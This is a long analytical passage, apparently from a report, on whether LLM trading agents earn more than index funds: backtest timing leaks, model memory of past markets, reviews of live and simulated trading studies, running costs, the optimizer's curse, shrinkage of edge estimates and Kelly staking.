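Several later papers defend optimisation. *In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) attributes its poor results to estimating expected returns from short samples. With longer samples, or simple but plausible assumptions, optimised portfolios usually beat equally weighted ones. *It's All in the Timing* (Kirby and Ostdiek, 2012) argues that DeMiguel and colleagues chose methods that are especially sensitive to estimation errors and trade too much. Simpler rules in the paper, such as holding less of an asset when its returns become more volatile, beat equal weighting. *Markowitz Meets Talmud* (Tu and Zhou, 2011) combines an optimised portfolio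 with an equally weighted one and finds that the mixture usually beats equal weighting alone.

These replies still support caution about forecasting returns from a few years of prices. An agent can estimate risk much more reliably, so it has better reason to use its own judgment about an asset's volatility than about its return. DeMiguel and colleagues also don't show that everyone should hold equal amounts of every asset. Equal weighting requires regular trading to restore the weights, while an index fund that weights companies by market value needs much less.

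### News that arrives too early

The corrections for multiple trials can't detect a mistake that inflates every strategy's results in every part of the test. One such mistake, which is easy to make, is matching news to prices by calendar date. Suppose a company's shares close at $50 at 16:00, the company announces high profits at 16:05, and the shares open at $52 the next morning. A backtest with this mistake can let the agent read the announcement and still buy at $50.

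Wang measured how much timing assumptions can change a test's result, using a simple rule and data from January to November 2026. The rule buys a share for one day after a headline reports that the company beat estimates or raised its outlook, and sells it short after a miss or a cut. When Wang matched headlines by calendar date and traded from close to close, the rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade over 444 trades. When Wang instead released each headline at its publication time and traded at the next market opening, it lost 6.7 basis points per trade over 458 trades.

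The difference came mainly from trades on 178 headlines that appeared after the market had closed. These trades earned an average of 103.0 basis points in the faulty test and lost 8.3 in the corrected one. In the faulty test they made more than the rule's total profit, so the other trades together must have lost money.

The same fault can make whole types of news look useful. Wang had a language model sort headlines into 11 types, such as earnings results and mergers, and mark each headline as good or bad for the share. Five of the 22 combinations seemed to predict the next day's return at the usual statistical threshold when Wang used calendar dates, but none did with publication times. For example, the apparent gain over the index from shorting a share after bad earnings news fell from 0.79% to 0.08%.

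Early news helped the language models much less. In a separate experiment, Wang gave two models the evening's headlines before they decided but still made them buy at the next day's opening price. This did not improve their returns, because the price had already moved. A backtest inflates returns most when it lets a model use tomorrow's news to trade at today's price.

Software can detect such leaks, but only if it tests the right days. Wang's check replaces all prices and headlines after a chosen cut-off day with random ones, then checks whether anything the agent saw up to that day has changed. Wang planted 48 leaks to test it. With cut-offs at fixed points in each period, the check caught 36. It missed the other 12 because the agents traded only every fifth day, and none of the cut-offs in the 2026 data fell on those days. When Wang moved the cut-offs to days when the agents made decisions,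 the check caught all 48.

### What the model remembers

A language model's training data may cover the period used to test it. If a model trained on text from 2025 is tested on whether to hold shares in February 2020, its training data may already include the crash that followed. Removing later news from the prompt doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

Wang measured this memory by asking models how particular shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving them any data. The answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. The model got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which was not clearly different from zero. The correlation for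 2022 was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.06 for the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

Wang then tested whether memory improved the models' forecasts. GPT-5.6 Luna received the same market data twice, once with the real names and once without, and its forecasts were no better with the names. In the trading runs, models that saw real names and dates earned 1.3 percentage points more on average, but they also held more of the market. Their stock picking did not measurably improve.

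Other evidence suggests that memory matters more. Sury's *Keeping Humans in the Loop* describes *Profit Mirage*, which found that agents' returns collapsed when they were tested on data from after the model's training cutoff. Even the best agents lost half or more of their performance. But ordinary overfitting could produce the same collapse if developers had adjusted their agents until they did well on the older data. Wang's comparison separates memory from overfitting better because it keeps the period fixed and changes only the names. However, it covers only one kind of trading task, and a model might use its memory more when asked about a famous crash.

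Testing only on data from after the training cutoff avoids the problem but leaves little data to test on. A model whose training data ended in February 2026 would have nine months of clean data by late November. Over one year, luck alone can move a Sharpe ratio by 1 in either direction, so nine months is too short to tell a good agent from a lucky one.

### What happened to earlier reported gains

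Many early papers tested trading agents on few shares over short periods. The test of FinMem, an agent with a memory of past events, covered five shares over six months, and that of TradingAgents, a team of several agents, covered three shares over three months. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) built FINSABER, a system for checking such results over two decades.

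They first repeated an earlier test of FinMem, covering October 2022 to April 2023. FinMem's developers had reported a gain of 62% on Tesla shares. In the new runs, it gained 20% with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and 5% with GPT-4o. Both results were still much better than holding Tesla, which fell by 20%. But on Netflix, FinMem gained 33% or 16%, depending on the model, while holding the shares gained 43%.

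Extending the test to 2004–2024, or as far back as the data went, removed most of the advantage. FinMem still earned more on Tesla than holding the shares would have, 42% a year against 38%, but on Netflix it earned 13% against 24% for holding.

Tesla and Netflix are also unusual choices because they are known for doing extremely well. A researcher who picks today's famous companies and tests a strategy on their old data is using information that no investor had at the time. The effect can be large. In Wang's own benchmark, equal investments in 56 companies, all large today, gained 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500.

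Li and colleagues reduced this bias by choosing shares from the S&P 500 as it stood at the start of each test window, including companies that later left the stock market. They used four selection methods, each covering between 63 and 91 companies over the whole period. The table shows average results for two of them, one that picked five shares at random and one that picked shares that had recently risen.

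| Strategy | Random: return a year | Random: Sharpe ratio | Recent winners: return a year | Recent winners: Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 0.32 | 9.9% | 0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 | 3.6% | 0.03 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 | 14.0% | 0.10 |

FinAgent, the other language-model agent in the test, earned the highest return on the recent winners, but with a lower Sharpe ratio than buying and holding the same shares. Its estimated alpha on those shares was 6.6% a year, which could easily have been luck (p = 0.35). Neither agent had a statistically significant alpha under any selection method.

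The models may have remembered parts of 2004–2024. That would have helped the agents, but they still lost to the default policy, so their failure is more convincing than a success would have been. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, so the results are better evidence about the earlier papers than about what current models can do. In Wang's newer test, none of the 91 runs had a significant alpha either.

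### JPMorgan's simulation

In July 2026, strategists at the bank JPMorgan reported a much better result. According to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026), a team led by Thomas Salopek tested eight agents on past data. All eight beat both a portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds and the bank's own rules-based model.

The agents used models from OpenAI and Anthropic. EMARKETER's *JPMorgan’s AI agents outperformed traditional investment portfolios in a simulation* explains that the agents sorted market conditions into types, including "Goldilocks" (healthy growth and moderate inflation) and stagflation (weak growth and high inflation), and chose their investments accordingly. 中财网's *摩根大通AI代理回测跑赢60/40组合* (2026), in Chinese, describes how they held more shares when growth was strong and more bonds when conditions worsened.

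In *AI基金经理更厉害？*, 李 reports that the best agent earned 0.7 percentage points a year more than the 60/40 portfolio over 20 simulated years, with lower volatility. On $100,000, that is $700 more in the first year. Because its volatility was lower, the agent probably didn't beat the portfolio just by holding more shares.

But a lead of 0.7 points could be luck, even over 20 years. Suppose the yearly gap between the agent and the 60/40 portfolio has a standard deviation of 4 points. The 20-year average would then typically vary by 4 ÷ √20, or about 0.9 points, through luck alone, which is more than the lead. For the lead to pass the usual test of statistical significance, the yearly gap would need a standard deviation below about 1.6 points. The agent was also the best of eight, so its result probably overstates its skill.

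Eight wins by these agents may be little stronger evidence than one. If each agent had an independent 50% chance of winning, all eight would win only once in 256 tries. But the agents used models from just two companies, had the same task and traded through the same history, so if one of them moved into bonds before the 2008 crash, the others probably did too.

Memory could explain such a shared success. The financial crisis of 2008, the pandemic crash of 2020 and the inflation of 2022 are among the most written-about events in recent economic history. A model can learn from that writing that late 2008 was a bad time to own shares, even if it can't recall any share prices. *JPMorgan's AI beat the 60-40 in tests; advisors aren't worried* (Shaw, 2026) reports that the researchers could not rule out that the systems had in effect cheated.

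The simulation shows that language models can turn economic data into a workable split between shares and bonds. They beat the 60/40 portfolio, but skill, memory or luck could each explain that. A loss would have been stronger evidence against them than the win is for them, because they may have remembered what happened in the markets. Hiding dates and names would help less here than in a test of individual shares, because a model could probably recognise 2008 from interest rates and unemployment alone.

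A test with new data would avoid the memory problem, but market conditions of this kind may change only once every few years, so an agent that decides every month could still face only a few real tests of its judgment in a decade. JPMorgan's strategists warned against accepting overconfident AI conclusions from such backtests, and wrote that they were "wary to hand off asset allocation decision-making to an agent".

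## How have AI agents done when they traded on their own judgment?

Most of the agents researchers have tested would have done better buying an index fund or not trading at all. A few made large profits, and in one study half of the models beat the market over 27 months. Where researchers broke down the agents' profits by source, nearly all the money came from a rising market or an investment style that was doing well, not from picking good shares.

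Some tests replay past prices. Others use live prices but pretend money (paper trading), and a few use real money. Real money makes a test more realistic because an order can fail or push the price up. But the results of a two-week test depend just as much on luck when the money is real.

### Small and mid-sized models on American shares

Wang's 91 runs covered six small or mid-sized models, so the results may not hold for the strongest ones. Each agent started with $100,000 and traded 56 large American companies in one of three periods: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, or January to mid-November 2026. After every fifth trading day, it read prices, indicators and headlines, then decided what to buy and sell. It could hold up to ten shares and paid realistic trading costs.

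The table shows average returns from the runs in which Wang hid the companies' names and the dates.

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.9% | −3.7% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.7% | −8.4% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.9% | −5.3% | 7.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 0.4% | 8.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7.4% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6% | −1.6% | −0.6% |
| S&P 500 fund | 17.2% | −18.6% | 12.1% |
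| Trend-following rule | 67.4% | −5.9% | 19.0% |

All six models beat the index fund in 2022 and trailed it in 2026. The main reason in both years was that the agents kept about half of their money in cash. An investor who is half in cash loses about half as much when the market falls and misses about half of the gain when it rises.

Holding cash would have helped the agents in 2020 if they had timed it well, but they timed it badly. On average, shares made up 69% of their portfolios when the market peaked on 19 February, but only 14% when it hit bottom on 23 March. By the end of June, most of the rebound had happened, and the agents still had only 42% of their money in shares. The index fund fell 33.7% in the crash, so it had to rise 51% to recover. An agent with 14% of its money in shares gains only about 7% from such a rise unless it buys more on the way up.

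Wang then removed the part of each return that came from the market and from three styles (company size, growth and recent winners). None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, which is the return left over. For any single run this is weak evidence, because a year of daily returns gives such a rough estimate that alpha would have had to be about 14% to be significant. The average alpha over all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so it is very unlikely that the agents as a group had an edge.

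The agents' individual trades showed little sign of skill. Of 9,101 purchases and sales, half came out ahead of the index over the next five days. Wang also replaced each share with a random one from the same industry on the same day. On average, the real trades ranked at the 54th percentile of these random ones, compared with the 50th expected from agents with no skill. Twenty days after a trade, the shares the agents had bought were 1.01% ahead of the index, and the shares they had sold were 0.94% ahead. Taking away the headlines did not measurably lower the agents' returns.

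The trend-following rule buys a share when its recent average price rises above its longer-term average. It beat every model's average result in 2020 and 2026, but five of the six models beat it in 2022. Its wins don't make it a good default, because it was the best of five textbook rules that Wang tried, and the other four all trailed the index fund in 2026. Testing it on a list of companies that are large today also raised its 2020 result. The index fund is a fairer comparison because a user could have chosen it without knowing which rule would win.

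### Five models that beat the Chinese market

Larger models have beaten an index in a simulation. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a million yuan each to trade the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, from January 2024 to April 2026. They replaced company names and dates with codes so the models couldn't rely on memory. The agents saw only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them, which they could look up with six tools before each day's trades.

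The index gained 36.9%, and five of the ten models beat it. The other five models' returns ranged from a gain of 21.9% to a loss of 24.2%. Zhu and colleagues split each model's return into a part shared by the whole market, a part from nine investment styles and a remainder from picking shares. The table shows the five models that beat the index and the one that did worst.

| Model | Total return | From the market | From styles | From picking shares |
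|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.3% | 41.8 | 29.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3% | 40.0 | 11.8 | −14.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 61.0% | 42.5 | 15.5 | −4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8% | 35.0 | 16.6 | 0.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.3% | 29.6 | 26.4 | −7.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2% | 32.1 | 22.0 | −77.8 |

The parts don't add up to the total because the total is the median of several runs, while the other columns are averages in percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only one of the ten models whose picks did not lose money. Every model gained from styles.

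Choosing a style is arguably also a judgment, and an agent that notices recent winners keep rising and moves the user's money into them does make the user richer. But a style that made money for 27 months in one rising market may not do so in the next, and a user can get the same exposure from a simple formula. The study's comparison results support this point. They cover 18 conventional machine-learning models, trained on older Chinese data and given nine standard price and volume measures. The best model gained 86.6%, about the same as Qwen, and its largest fall from a peak was 7.4%, compared with 24.5% for Qwen. Some of the 18 also trailed the index, including a plain linear model that gained 29.6%.

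The four models with the worst picks also traded the most. Their yearly turnover was 73 to 101 times the value of their portfolios, compared with 14 to 44 times for the five winners. The simulator charged 0.05% on purchases and 0.15% on sales, so a turnover of 100 times would cost at least 10% of the portfolio a year. The households Barber and Odean studied also earned less the more they traded, though none traded nearly this much.

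### Thousands of agents with their users' settings

In these simulations, researchers chose the instructions. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) instead studied two fleets of agents that ordinary users had set up themselves. Barton and colleagues work for the laboratory that built both systems, so they have unusually complete records. They also have a reason to report good results, but most of the results they report are bad.

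The first fleet, DX Terminal Pro, traded real money for 21 days in February and March 2026. Users put the cryptocurrency ether into 3,505 accounts, and copies of one Qwen model used it to trade 12 memecoins, tokens with no business behind them. Each user set five sliders, including ones for risk and trade size, and could write a strategy in plain English.

16% of the accounts made a profit, and the median account kept about 49% of its money. Together, users withdrew 92% of the ether they had put in, so either the larger accounts lost much less or a few accounts made large gains. The 87 users who set the sliders and never wrote to their agents did best, with 41% in profit, although they may differ from the rest in other ways.

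Each trade in this market cost 2.3%, so an account that moved all its money into a token and back 15 times would lose half of it even if prices never changed. The operator also removed the weakest token from time to time. These harsh rules make the losses weak evidence of how the same agents would have done with ordinary shares.

The fleet's behaviour is more relevant to other markets because it shows what can happen when many people use the same model. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought a token called FEET within an hour, at up to 441 purchases a minute. Each purchase tends to push the price up for the next buyer. Of the 908 accounts that bought on the day FEET launched, 82 still held it when Barton and colleagues checked, and 89% of those 82 were losing money. The agents' portfolios also became more alike over the three weeks.

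The second fleet, DXAP, traded mostly with pretend money. From June to August 2026, between 500 and 600 agents traded perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader bet on a price with borrowed money. Most accounts started with a pretend $10,000 and traded at live prices from the Hyperliquid exchange. Six users also traded with real money, in 5,035 transactions of up to $2,000. Barton and colleagues analysed all the accounts together, so their totals don't show the real-money results separately.

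By late July the DXAP agents had lost $217,000, most of it simulated money. Without fees they would still have lost $148,000. They did worse than the frequent traders Barber and Odean studied, who did about as well as other households before costs.

Barton and colleagues also compared the agents with human traders on Hyperliquid who had between $1,000 and $100,000. Over four days in August, 41% of the agents' completed trades made money, compared with 50% of the humans' trades. Over the week, 15% of active agents were ahead, compared with 53% of the humans. A week is a short time, and the agents bet on rising prices more often than the humans did (78% of new positions against about 60%), so a fall in the market would have hurt them more. But the simulation made the agents' results look better than they should have, because it charged nothing for holding a position and always filled orders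 at the current price.

### Position sizes that ignored risk

The DXAP agents' clearest mistake was to borrow as much for a volatile coin as for a less volatile one. At 5× leverage, a stake of $1,000 controls a position of $5,000, so a 2% fall in the price costs $100, a tenth of the stake. If the price falls far enough, the exchange closes the position to protect the loan, which is called liquidation, and the trader loses most or all of the stake.

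Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by how much the coin had been moving. Prices typically moved 0.3% in an hour in the calmest group and 1.8% in the wildest. Median leverage was 5× in all six groups, so a typical hour's move was about 1.5% of the stake in the calmest group and 9% in the wildest. The median position lost 0.1% in the calmest group and 1.0% in the wildest, and liquidations rose from 0.7% of positions to 4.3%.

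Only 205 positions ended in liquidation, but they accounted for 74% of all the money lost on losing trades. An agent could have avoided many of these losses without predicting prices by halving its leverage whenever a coin's volatility doubled.

The agents' own judgment was only partly to blame for their losses. The user's risk slider largely determined leverage, and when users named a figure in their instructions, the agents mostly followed it. When Wang gave three models accounts that let them borrow, none of them borrowed. An agent that lost money with 5× leverage may therefore have been using leverage its user chose.

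### Buying what gets attention

Agents in very different tests made similar choices, buying whatever had recently risen or appeared in the news. *AI Managed Household Portfolios* (Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan, 2026) asked several language models to recommend shares for a household. It recorded their answers each day before anyone knew the results, so neither memory nor early news could have helped the models.

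The models chose shares mainly by how much media attention the companies received. Their portfolios leaned towards large companies, recent winners and shares that were expensive compared with the companies' accounting value. Carlin and colleagues found that the portfolios did not earn significantly more than shares that were similar in these three respects, whether the household held the same shares throughout or the model kept changing them. They describe the study as preliminary, and a longer record could still reveal a small advantage.

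The recommended portfolios were also undiversified. Even if each share is a fair bet, this exposes the user to more risk without any reason to expect a higher return. For example, if every share has a volatility of 40% and any two have a correlation of 0.3, a portfolio of five shares has a volatility of about 27%, compared with about 22% for a portfolio of 100.

Wang also found that all five models that traded regularly were more likely to buy shares with good headlines, but the headlines had almost no relation to the following week's returns. In the Chinese test, which included no news, the models favoured volatile shares whose prices had just moved. The conventional machine-learning models mostly held less volatile shares with steady upward trends.

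The layout of a screen can steer agents' attention. DXAP showed its agents a list of nine coins: the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most traded. Of the agents' new positions, 47% were in coins on the list, compared with about 9% if they had chosen at random. Agents were 1.75 times as likely to buy the coin ranked third among the gainers as the one ranked fourth, which was not on the list. The two coins were otherwise similar, so this part of the agents' judgment reflected someone's decision to show three gainers instead of four.

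Agents didn't profit from following the list. The fast-rising coins they bought had gained an average of 1.4% in the four hours before the purchase. Over the next four hours the price fell by 0.07%, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

### Why agents lost so much less on Polymarket

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A contract at 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. An agent makes money only if its estimate beats the price by enough to cover the costs.

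In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 of real money each to trade on Kalshi, an American prediction market, from 12 January to 9 March 2026. For the last four weeks, the models also traded with real money on Polymarket, a rival market.

| Model | Kalshi return | Kalshi trades | Polymarket return | Polymarket trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 361 | −0.1% | 95 |
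| Grok 4.20 (test version) | −20.0% | 424 | −1.9% | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 452 | −0.4% | 127 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 886 | −2.7% | 86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 664 | −1.8% | 155 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 129 | 0.0% | 0 |

The average loss was 24% on Kalshi and 1.1% on Polymarket. The Polymarket test was half as long, which explains some of the gap. Zhang and colleagues report an average Kalshi loss of 22.6% over the same four weeks, but this seems inconsistent with their own account values. The average account was already down 13.8% on 14 February, so it lost only about 12% of its remaining value after that date, which is still about ten times the loss on Polymarket.

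Together, the agents made about 17 trades a day on Polymarket and 51 on Kalshi. They lost about $1.40 per trade on Polymarket and $4.90 on Kalshi. Fewer trades and smaller losses per trade explain similar shares of the gap in total losses. Grok 4.1 Fast got the best result on Polymarket by never trading.

The agents' smaller loss per trade on Polymarket could come from smaller positions, better choices or prices that happened to suit them. On Kalshi, every agent received the same list of 29 types of market, and between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions were bets on the weather. Some of the people taking the other side of those bets probably had specialist forecasts, while the agents had a basic web search. On Polymarket, the agents could search the whole exchange for markets they understood better. Testing these explanations would require giving the same models the same list on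 both exchanges.

Trading costs made the losses worse. The buying price on these markets is often 2 to 5 cents above the selling price, so an agent that buys at 50 cents and sells immediately might get only 48, a 4% loss even if its forecast was right. The agents closed between 51% and 83% of their positions before the event was decided, and most models lost money on average on these early exits.

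A high success rate didn't guarantee a profit. On Polymarket, 71% of Grok 4.20's settled positions won, the highest rate in the study, but it still lost 1.9%. A trader who wins most positions can lose money by paying too much for them. If each contract costs 80 cents and 71% of them pay out $1, the average loss is 9 cents per contract. Grok 4.20 made only 18 trades, so the 71% is based on very few positions.

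Zhang and colleagues tested four newer models for three days with pretend money. On Polymarket, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.1%. Three days is too short to draw any conclusions about either model.

### Agents that won competitions

The best-known profitable results come from Alpha Arena, a series of contests run by the American lab Nof1. According to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026, in Chinese), each model trades real money without human help, and its gains and losses are public.

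In the first season, which ended in November 2025, six models traded cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks with $10,000 each. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports that Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489. The other four finished with between $4,126 and $5,799, with GPT-5 last. Together the six models lost about 30% of their money. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts GPT-5's loss at 63%, slightly more than the 59% implied by ForkLog's figures.

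In the next contest, which ended on 3 December 2025, the models traded technology shares. Grok 4.20 won with $14,673, a gain of 47% in two weeks, according to Aigazine. 80eight's *AI trading engines keep up their losing streak* (2026) reports that every other model lost money.

The 47% gain was the best of many results. Aigazine gives the total stake as $320,000, which would be 32 accounts of $10,000. If luck alone gives two-week results a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the best of 32 independent accounts should finish about 42 points above the average. How the winner does in a second contest is better evidence of its skill than the size of its first win. On Kalshi, a test version of Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on 6 February after 17 days of correct predictions. Five days later it lost 9% in a single session, when several related bets went wrong together, and it ended the test down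 20%.

Qwen models have the best record across several contests, coming first in currencies, in Alpha Arena's cryptocurrency season and in the Chinese share test. Jiang, Li and colleagues had leading models trade in live currency markets for *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* The University of Hong Kong, where the study took place, reported that Qwen gained 9.9% and DeepSeek lost 15.1%. Models that traded more or took more risk did not reliably earn more.

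Qwen's three wins could be luck, because nobody had predicted them, they came from different versions of Qwen, and any company's models could have stood out. In the Chinese test, the only one that separated the effect of an agent's style from that of its picks, Qwen's picks lost a little money. Both of the losing fleets that Barton and colleagues studied also ran mainly on Qwen. DeepSeek came second in the first Alpha Arena season, then did badly in currencies and gained only 1.4% in the Chinese test. An agent's user would have had little reason to choose a model by its last result.

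Longer contests would help, but a live contest can't be repeated. Wang gives the example of LiveTradeBench, which ran for 50 days. A model released later can't trade on those days, so nobody can compare it fairly with the models that did. Researchers can repeat StockBench, which replays the months after the models' training ended, but it covers only one market.

None of these studies reports results for GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 4.8, the models Robinhood's customers could choose in its September demonstration. Better models may well analyse companies better, but they will also face other traders who use the same models, so improvement alone doesn't give any one trader an advantage.

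### What an agent costs to run

An agent has to pay for its own thinking before its user gains anything. Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, a survey of the field, give a simple formula for the yearly cost of the model:

yearly cost = trading days × decisions per day × cost per decision

The cost per decision varies widely between models. In June 2026, Barton and colleagues gave three models 416 situations that DXAP agents had faced. Claude Fable 5 cost $203.61 in total, or about 49 cents per situation, while Qwen3.7-Plus cost $8.25, or about 2 cents. The table applies these figures to a $10,000 account over 252 trading days.

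| How often the agent decides | Claude Fable 5: yearly cost | Share of account | Qwen3.7-Plus: yearly cost | Share of account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once a week | $25 | 0.25% | $1 | 0.01% |
| Once a day | $123 | 1.2% | $5 | 0.05% |
| Seven times a day | $863 | 8.6% | $35 | 0.35% |
| Every 15 minutes | $3,207 | 32% | $130 | 1.3% |

With one decision a day, the cheaper model costs about as much as an index fund, and the more expensive one costs more than a typical active fund. These comparisons leave out trading costs and data feeds. An agent that reads long company reports before each decision would cost more.

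Claude Fable 5, the more expensive model, did not choose measurably better trades than the Qwen models. Barton and colleagues scored each choice by how far it fell short of the best result available, and the three models' average shortfalls differed by only about 0.01 percentage points. But Claude Fable 5 was much more consistent. When the researchers repeated a situation and required a trade, it changed its choice in 35% of cases, while the Qwen models changed theirs in 90–95%. The test covered seven days of short-term trading, where a better model may have little chance to outperform, so it doesn't show that the models would be equally good at valuing a company.

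A larger account helps cover an agent's running cost only if the agent has an edge. If an agent costs $123 a year and its decisions add 0.5% before that cost, it breaks even on an account of $24,600. If its decisions add nothing, it can't break even on an account of any size. If they lose 2.3% a year, the average alpha in Wang's runs, a larger account loses more dollars.

Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Trading Systems Pay for Their Own Intelligence?*, similarly found that whether an agent's decisions earned more than they cost depended mainly on the quality of those decisions. They checked this with TradeLens, a tool that uses an agent's trading records and computing logs. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose poor assets, and GLM-4.7 bought and sold at bad times. Account size, trading frequency and agent design mattered only because they increased or reduced the effect of good or bad timing.

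Prices can also move while the model thinks. *Agents Are Not Algorithms* describes an experiment that varied how much the agents reasoned and how fast the market moved. With more reasoning, agents chose better among the offers they received, but they also tried to accept offers that had expired and got stuck with assets they needed to sell. They did best when the model only judged the offers, while ordinary software did the calculations and sold the assets afterwards. This made them competitive with a fixed algorithm that didn't use a language model.

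## Can an AI agent tell whether it has an edge?

Before a trade, an agent can judge its edge only from its own estimate. That estimate is likely to be too high, even if the agent's errors cancel out on average, because the agent trades on the estimates that look best. Language models also tend to be overconfident, which makes the overestimate worse.

### The best-looking option disappoints

Suppose an agent studies three shares that will all do exactly as well as the index. The errors in its estimates of their edge average zero and have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The agent buys the share with the highest estimate, which will average 0.85% even though the true edge is zero. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. With 30 such shares, the highest estimate averages about 2%, according to *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

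The best of many worthless backtests looks good for the same reason. But the curse also affects an agent that makes one careful estimate of each option, even without hundreds of tests.

The curse weakens when one option is much better than the others. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) gave figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. If the spacing equals one standard deviation of the estimation errors, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.54 standard deviations, and the agent picks the best option 73% of the time. If the spacing is three times as large, the shortfall is only 0.07 standard deviations, and the agent picks the best option 98% of the time. Large, heavily traded shares are probably closer to equal in true value, because other investors have already bid up any obvious bargain.

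Choosing the option with the highest estimate can still be the right decision. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, explains that the mistake is to believe the estimate when judging how much the decisions are worth. Suppose an agent compares two shares every week, again with errors of 1 percentage point and no true edge. The higher estimate averages 0.56%, so an agent that adds up these expected gains will predict a lead of about 29 percentage points over a year. Its picks do no harm before costs, but the prediction could persuade a user to sell an index fund.

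### How far to shrink an estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the agent knew about such trades beforehand. Suppose the true edges of the trades an agent considers have a mean of zero and a variance of τ². Zero is a reasonable starting point because active investors as a group match the market before costs. The agent's estimate is the true edge plus an unrelated error with variance σ². The correction follows in three steps:

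1. The variance of the estimates is τ² + σ², because they contain both the true edges and the errors.
2. The covariance between the estimates and the true edges is τ², because the errors are unrelated to the true edges.
3. If both follow a bell curve, the expected true edge rises in a straight line with the estimate, and the slope is the covariance divided by the variance.

This gives:

expected true edge = estimate × τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

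Suppose the agent estimates an edge of 2%, true edges have a standard deviation (τ) of 0.5%, and errors have a standard deviation (σ) of 2%. The expected true edge is 2% × 0.25 ÷ 4.25, or about 0.12%. If the trade costs 0.2%, the agent should not make it. It would need an estimate above 3.4% to expect a profit.

Better research helps by reducing σ, the standard deviation of the errors. If σ were 1%, the same estimate would leave an expected edge of 0.4%. Averaging several answers from one model helps less than it might seem, because it reduces random variation but leaves any mistake the model makes every time.

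The correction can also change which trade looks best. Suppose another share has an estimated edge of 1%, but the agent knows that business well and the error in its estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5%. The expected edge on this share is 0.5%, four times that of the share with the 2% estimate. If all the errors are equally large, the correction leaves the order unchanged and affects only whether to trade.

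Several readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that nobody knows the right starting assumptions. The objection is serious because whether the agent should trade depends heavily on τ, the standard deviation of true edges. If τ were 2% instead of 0.5%, the 2% estimate would imply an expected edge of 1%, and the agent should trade.

An agent could measure the shrinkage factor by recording its estimates and checking how much later results rise with them. But results are noisy, so this can take many trades. If a share's return relative to the index has a standard deviation of 4% over the holding period, the agent in the example would need about 4,400 independent trades to distinguish its factor of 0.06 from zero. According to *Valuing Winners* (2026), the best correction depends on the decision-maker's aim, such as valuing the chosen option accurately or minimizing the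 loss from missing the best one.

### The cost of betting on a false edge

An agent also has to decide how much to stake. The Kelly rule, from 1956, gives the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run if the agent's probabilities are correct. Suppose a contract costs q and pays $1 if an event happens, and the agent believes the event has probability p. If the agent stakes a share f of its wealth, its expected growth per bet is:

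p × ln(1 + f × (1 − q) ÷ q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

The first part covers a win and the second a loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives the stake that maximises growth:

f = (p − q) ÷ (1 − q)

If the price is 50 cents and the agent believes the probability is 60%, it should stake 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 20% of its wealth. A win multiplies its wealth by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. If the true probability is only 50%, wins and losses are equally common, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. The agent typically loses about 2% per bet, although the bets are fair.

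The table shows what a typical $10,000 account would hold after 100 such bets. It ignores trading costs.

| True probability | Staking 20% (full Kelly) | Staking 10% (half Kelly) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $74,900 | $45,000 |
| 55% | $9,900 | $16,500 |
| 50% | $1,300 | $6,000 |

An agent that stakes the full Kelly amount makes nothing if only half of its supposed edge is real. If it stakes half that amount, it still grows the account by 65%. If none of the edge is real, most users lose money, although large gains in a few lucky accounts keep the average at $10,000.

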